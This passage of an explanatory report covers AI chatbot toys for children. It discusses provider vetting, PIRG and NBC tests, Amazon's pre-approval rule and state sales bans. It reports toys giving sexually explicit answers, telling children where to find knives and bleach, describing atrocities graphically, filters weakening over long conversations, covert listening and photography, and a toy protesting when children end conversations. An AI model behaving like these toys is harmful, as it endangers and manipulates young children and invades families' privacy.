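An outsider has no good way to tell which of these explanations is right. A researcher who monitors the bear's internet traffic can see it contact FoloToy's server, but not what that server contacts next. Asking the bear which model it uses is also unreliable, because a system prompt can make a model give any name, and models sometimes misidentify themselves even without such instructions.

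OpenAI is better placed, but its answer to PIRG may cover only the accounts it knows belong to FoloToy. To find a hidden account, it could search for requests containing the bear's name or standing instructions. Landymore complained that OpenAI would not clarify the matter.

In its contract, OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to restore a suspended customer's access promptly after verifying that the customer has fixed the problem. The ban was still in place more than three months after FoloToy announced its audit and new safety rules. This suggests that either OpenAI was not satisfied with them or it had ended the relationship for some other reason, and people buying the bear could not find out which.

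### Who is responsible for a toy's replies

Cross accused the AI companies of "leaving child safety up to unvetted third parties and walking away". She found it senseless that companies with no child-safe version of their own chatbots would let anyone with a credit card build a children's product on the same technology. *AI chatbots aren't for kids...so why are they in toys?* (2026), an email to supporters from PIRG's Wisconsin group, WISPIRG, went further and claimed that the companies themselves had said their products "aren't safe" for children under 13. That overstates OpenAI's position, which is that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13. COPPA may partly explain that limit.

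OpenAI told PIRG that its policies apply to every developer using its API and that it acts against those who break them. It also runs classifiers, programs that sort text into categories and flag what appears to violate the rules. Anthropic pointed to its usage policy and to developers' duty to add guardrails. Google and xAI did not respond to NBC.

The providers have a reasonable case for giving toymakers the main responsibility. A toymaker knows what age its product is for, decides what the toy may discuss and can test the finished product. It can also restrict a toy more tightly than a general chatbot, as Curio largely did, so a provider does not have to release its own children's chatbot before letting other companies build products for children.

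But providers know more about a toy's users than this argument implies, because they receive the system prompt along with the child's words. If a toymaker instructs the model to speak as a friendly bear to a four-year-old, the provider can see from the prompt that the toy is meant for a young child. OpenAI could search for such instructions and then question the account's owner. Its Services Agreement already allows it to use customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Toymakers could leave the child's age out of the prompt to avoid attention, but their toys would then be more likely to talk to a child as if to an adult.

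The contract also puts most of the financial risk on the toymaker. A customer is "solely responsible" for judging whether the model's output suits its product, and must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over that product. With some exceptions, OpenAI's liability to the customer is capped at what the customer paid it in the previous twelve months. Such terms are common in business software, and a bank with lawyers and insurance can accept them. A small toymaker overseas may have neither, and its promise to cover the costs of an injured child's claim could be worth very little.

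Rachel Franz of Fairplay told NBC that the AI companies and toymakers were having a "who's on first?" debate, referring to the comedy routine in which two men talk past each other. Franz wanted the providers to keep their models out of children's products altogether. Her position follows from Fairplay's view that no AI toy is safe, but someone who thinks a good AI toy is possible can still object to the sign-up process. The toymaker's responsibility does not explain why a provider shouldn't ask whether a customer makes toys, especially when Anthropic already asks.

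### New tools for developers since March

On 24 March 2026, three weeks after PIRG's study, OpenAI released safety policies for developers whose products serve teenagers. The policies are written instructions that developers can give a model so that it checks text for unsuitable material. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) lists six subjects: graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. OpenAI described the policies as a starting point and did not guarantee that they would keep teenagers safe.

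OpenAI published the policies as open source, so developers can adapt them. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media welcomed this, saying that many developers had been starting from scratch. The policies on sexual content and roleplay might well have caught Kumma's worst conversations. However, the six subjects covered don't include toys urging children not to leave. A rule that suits a fifteen-year-old asking about knives may also be much too permissive for a four-year-old.

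OpenAI's other recent guidance has the same gap. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to consider misuse from the start, but it concentrates on child sexual abuse material. This guidance makes sense for a company that does not expect users under 13, but it is less helpful to the toymakers that OpenAI supplies, whose toys may be for three-year-olds.

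### What vetting could and could not stop

Questions at sign-up would mostly catch developers who are honest or careless. Google could turn away a toymaker that had never read its terms, and OpenAI could ask for test results before a toy went on sale. Without such checks, Google's ban may favour careless toymakers, who will keep using its models while conscientious ones obey the ban and go elsewhere.

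A dishonest developer could answer falsely, but toymakers are easier to catch than most developers because they have to advertise. Providers could buy the toys that carry their names and test them as PIRG did. If each toy cost less than $200, like those PIRG tested in 2025, 25 would cost under $5,000, a trivial expense for Google or OpenAI. Testing would also expose sellers who use the providers' names falsely.

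Vetting by one provider cannot keep a toymaker away from every model. Kumma could also run on Mistral's models, and a toymaker needs no provider's approval to use an open-weight model. NBC News noted in its earlier toy investigation that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, bars under-13s from its chatbot. But DeepSeek also publishes model files for anyone to download. Once a toymaker has a copy, DeepSeek cannot see the conversations or shut the toy off. The toymaker still needs computers to run the model, and a small firm would probably rent them from a hosting company, which could set its own rules.

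Strict vetting might therefore push some toymakers towards models that nobody monitors. This is a real drawback, but probably a limited one while an account with a large provider is easier to use and the provider's name helps to sell toys. A rule has to apply to the toy itself to cover every AI toy, whichever model it uses. Public Citizen's *AI is not a Toy* offers state legislators a model bill that would prohibit all AI toys.

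## New tests, retailers' removals and California's sales ban, November and December 2026

In mid-November 2026 PIRG published *Trouble in Toyland 2026*, its second annual report to include AI toys. PIRG tested seven AI toys, including six it bought on Amazon, according to TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026). A year earlier it had told parents how to choose and check an AI toy. This time it warned them to stay away from AI toys, according to Tangermann's *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (2026). This change brought PIRG's advice close to Fairplay's.

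### Two failures and a repaired bear

The GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed toy, and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny both gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects, according to Daily Voice. The panda listed ten places to look for knives, explained how to light a match and added a remark about avoiding burns. The bunny suggested where to find bleach, batteries, knives and plastic bags. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, as Kumma's had in 2025.

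Alilo had less excuse than GoLabs, because PIRG had already found problems with its bunny in December 2025. Alilo said at the time that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". Eleven months later it was charging $4.99 a month for the bunny's chatbot, and PIRG concluded that any fix had "proven insufficient".

Kumma, by contrast, now cut off unsuitable conversations, even long ones. PIRG's test is independent evidence that FoloToy's repair, which the company had audited itself, worked and lasted. Miko 3 had improved too. According to Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, it was less likely to protest when researchers ended a conversation, and they noted that its chatbot could be turned off entirely.

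The privacy results were worse. Curio's Grok still listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on, and so did Ropet's robotic pet, the Kamomo. The Kamomo also photographed a researcher unexpectedly, even in "Minor Mode", which Ropet claims stops it from taking new photos. This is arguably worse than an open microphone, because a parent who had turned on Minor Mode would have good reason to think the toy wouldn't take photos.

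Most of what outsiders know about the models in these toys comes from the toymakers. Alilo, FoloToy and Curio had all named OpenAI before, but their toys may have been running other models in November. Either Alilo was still using OpenAI's model, and a year of bad publicity had not led OpenAI to cut it off, or Alilo had switched to a model that was no safer as Alilo used it in the bunny.

R.J. Cross, who led the research, repeated her March criticism of the AI companies and told Giella that she wanted retailers and AI developers to "take a bit more responsibility".

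### NBC News and the plush cat

NBC News tested three of Amazon's top-ranking AI toys the same month. One was the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat that Contixo advertised for "safe roleplay" with children as young as three. When reporters asked the cat about historical atrocities, it described killings and sexual violence in graphic detail. According to Antipov's (2026) report on the Russian site SecurityLab, *Изнасилования, массовые казни и возрастной ценз от трех лет*, Contixo says on its website that the $159.99 cat runs on ChatGPT, but the exact model is unknown.

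The testers were adults. An eight-year-old with history homework might also ask the toy cat about a massacre, though few three-year-olds would. A suitable answer for an eight-year-old would leave out most of what the cat told the testers.

The other two toys had more ordinary faults, which a child would be much more likely to encounter. The Smile Leizi AI Companion kept switching from English to Mandarin. Fitkol's B.B. Hue rabbit, which its seller advertised as a learning aid for preschoolers and a helper for autistic children, misspelled "apple" and "playground". Smile told NBC that it had withdrawn some toys because of such problems, and Contixo and Fitkol did not reply.

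### Removals one toy at a time

Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to take down the cat after NBC contacted them. Amazon, which had sold the cat to NBC, was still offering it on 17 November, Tangermann reported, but later removed it. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reports that by 20 November Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had also pulled toys that PIRG had flagged, including the Alilo bunny.

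This approach makes testers do the retailers' checking. PIRG and NBC tested ten toys between them, and Amazon alone listed more than 50.

That count comes from a letter that more than 155 child advocacy groups and experts sent to the chief executives of Amazon and eBay on 23 November. In Fairplay's release on the letter, *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition*, Verghese (2026) adds that the coalition found nearly 30 AI toys on Amazon's British site in late October. Prices in the American listings ranged from $29 to $499, and little-known outside vendors sold most of the toys. Many listings had "for kids 3+" in the title but an age of 16 to 18 in their settings. One plush bunny for ages three and up connected to ChatGPT, despite the chatbot's age limit. Several listings advertised the ability to clone a family member's voice.

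The coalition made four demands:

- suspend all listings of chatbot toys marketed to, or likely to be used by, children under 16;
- keep them off sale until independent tests show that they are safe for children's minds and privacy as well as their bodies;
- stop listings that sell chatbots to children as friends, and correct contradictory age labels;
- warn people who have already bought the toys, and offer refunds.

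It argued that sellers should have to show a product is safe before it reaches children. It also pointed out that companies can change a toy's AI remotely, so even Kumma's good result may not last.

At first, Amazon said that it required outside sellers to comply with applicable laws, and eBay said that it continually evaluated its policies. Amazon's answer did not address the complaint, because most of the toys the coalition objected to were still legal.

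### Amazon's pre-approval rule

On 2 December, nine days after the letter, Amazon confirmed that it was removing AI toys from brands it had not approved, and that a brand must now get approval before selling one (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests*). An approved toy must suit children, have content filters and comply with privacy law, including by getting parental consent where the law requires it. It must also let parents control its use and review or delete their child's data.

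TechSpot compared the rule to Amazon's treatment of life jackets, car tyres and fire extinguishers. Amazon lets most products go on sale without advance approval but does extra screening of goods that could endanger health or safety. Depending on the product, a seller may need more liability insurance, a test by an outside laboratory or repeated testing.

Amazon has not disclosed which of these it will demand for toys, and Fairplay's Rachel Franz told Giella that it was unclear how the approvals would work. The difference matters because the panda and the bunny already had filters, which became less effective over a long conversation. A seller of either toy could truthfully tick a box for "content filtering", and only a long test would reveal the problem. It is also unclear whether a brand needs new approval when it changes the AI model in its toy.

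Amazon's reported conditions do not require toymakers to name the AI model they use or show that its provider allows use by small children. Amazon could add both requirements with little effort. A toymaker using Google's models would then have to explain how it complied with Google's ban on using them in products for under-18s, and Amazon would be enforcing a rule that Google has struggled to enforce.

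Some reports overstated the change. WSB-TV's *Amazon removes AI toys for safety concerns after Channel 2 investigation* (2026) reported that Amazon would pull all AI toys until they were proven safe. Amazon told the station only that brands "must be pre-approved and meet additional safety and privacy requirements". Its statement did not mention independent proof or refunds for earlier buyers.

Fairplay listed Miko, Curio, Ebloma, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo, Contixo and Fitkol among the brands whose toys Amazon had removed. The removals included toys from Miko, which had improved, as well as the worst performers. AI companions marketed to adults stayed on sale, and Franz said that a few children's toys had "slipped through the cracks". Toys that families already own can keep talking for as long as the makers run their servers, because taking a toy off a website is not a recall, as Antipov noted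 of the plush cat.

eBay had not followed Amazon by 3 December, according to Franz. Walmart told Giella that it had controls to block AI toys for children that did not meet its certification requirements. Walmart's website had nonetheless carried both the cat and the bunny until outsiders tested them, so either those controls missed the toys or certification did not cover what they might say.

### What California's law prohibits

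Governor Gavin Newsom had signed California's Senate Bill 867 on 10 September, before any of these tests. The bill's author was Steve Padilla, the state senator who had questioned Mattel and OpenAI in January. California State Assembly staff listed the advocacy group Children Now as the bill's sponsor, and paediatricians and PIRG's California group among its supporters. The California Retailers Association and the Civil Justice Association of California opposed it.

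The ban takes effect on 1 January 2027 and expires on 1 January 2031. According to GovBuddy's copy of the official text, *SB 867* (2026), no person may make or sell a toy that includes a companion chatbot, offer one to a retailer, or possess one with intent to sell it. Families can keep the toys they already own.

The law defines a toy as any physical item designed, made or marketed for children under 16 to play with. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that holds adaptive, human-like conversations, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. This definition excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and smart speakers that neither form relationships nor tend to stir emotions.

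The ban clearly covers most AI toys, since their makers sell them as best friends. A toy that forgets each conversation is a less clear case, because its maker could argue that it cannot sustain a relationship. A game of Uno with a voice that only explains the rules would probably fall outside the ban.

Senator Padilla's office originally proposed covering toys for anyone under 18. The final limit is 16, which is still higher than the minimum age of 13 that Mattel attributed to OpenAI. A Mattel chatbot doll for 13-year-olds could therefore meet that minimum and still be illegal to sell in California.

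Violators of SB 867 will face the same civil liability as companies that break California's existing rules on companion chatbots, but the law's text sets no amounts. Selling a toy with a companion chatbot will not be a crime under this law, unlike selling a toy contaminated with toxic substances, which is a misdemeanour in the state.

The ban's text does not mention model providers. OpenAI or Google would break the ban by making or selling a toy itself but, on a plain reading, not by selling API access to a company that does. California's older chatbot rules apply to an "operator", defined as whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. That describes the toymaker better than the model provider. California has banned the sale of these toys within the state but has not decided what a provider owes a child who talks to its model through one.

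The ban is harder to apply to online marketplaces, because its text does not mention them and a site such as eBay might argue that its users are the sellers. Amazon, however, told KQED that it would not sell the toys in California once the ban began (*Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*, 2026).

### New York, Pennsylvania and Congress

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar ban on 24 November. It lasts five years from 22 February 2027 and covers toys for children aged 12 and under, so Mattel's doll for 13-year-olds might be legal there. A bill in Pennsylvania's House proposes a three-year moratorium, and members of Congress have introduced legislation for a nationwide ban. According to Constantin, the European Union's new toy safety rules instead require makers of connected toys to assess the risks to children's mental health, which leaves them a way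 to keep selling the toys.

### Arguments over a ban

The Reason Foundation had warned that California's bill would deprive children of useful technology, and PIRG's new results partly supported that warning. Kumma and Miko 3 both improved within a year, yet the ban applies to them just as it does to the Alilo bunny. A company that can't sell its toy has little reason to improve it. Miko told Giella that PIRG had found its guardrails the most consistent, that it held a children's privacy certification and that it beat leading general-purpose models in its own safety tests. Privacy certification does not cover everything a robot might say, and Miko ran the safety tests itself, but PIRG found the improvement independently.

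Supporters of a ban reply that being less bad than the bunny is a low standard. Franz said that nobody had proven any AI toy "safe and beneficial", and better filters do not address her worry about children bonding with chatbots. Common Sense Media found that most parents want AI toys mainly for learning, but that the toys it tested were glitchy and designed to create emotional attachment. Banning a toy rabbit that can't spell "apple" would take little away from children's education. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) adds that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy", and that AI toys often reverse this by doing the child's share of the playing.

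The supporters have the stronger argument about the toys now on sale, but less clearly so about toys that might come out during the four-year moratorium. Padilla defended the moratorium as time to write proper rules, but SB 867 orders no research and sets no standard that a toy could meet to return to sale early. If nobody does the research or writes the standards, California will face the same question in 2031 with little more evidence.

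A ban may also move sales elsewhere. Contixo advertises its cat on its own website, eBay has not acted, and a Californian could drive to Nevada. Small vendors abroad would be hard to sue, and their customers would lose whatever screening a large retailer provides. But Franz describes Amazon and eBay as the two largest distributors of AI toys, and most parents looking for a present will not search for a banned toy. A state ban also binds companies that might otherwise change their minds. Amazon could drop its rule as quickly as it adopted it, and consumer advocates quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) said that "we cannot rely on corporations" to decide whether toys are safe.

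Relabelling is the easiest way around a ban, and the listings with two different ages suggest that some sellers have already tried something like it. A seller could call a talking bear a companion for adults, a category that Amazon left on sale. Franz has urged Amazon to watch for such loopholes. California's definition partly closes this loophole, because a product counts as a toy if its maker designed it or marketed it for children's play. A bear advertised "for kids 3+" would be covered whatever age its settings gave. If the seller never mentioned children, a court would have to decide from the bear, its voice and its stories whether its maker designed it for children.
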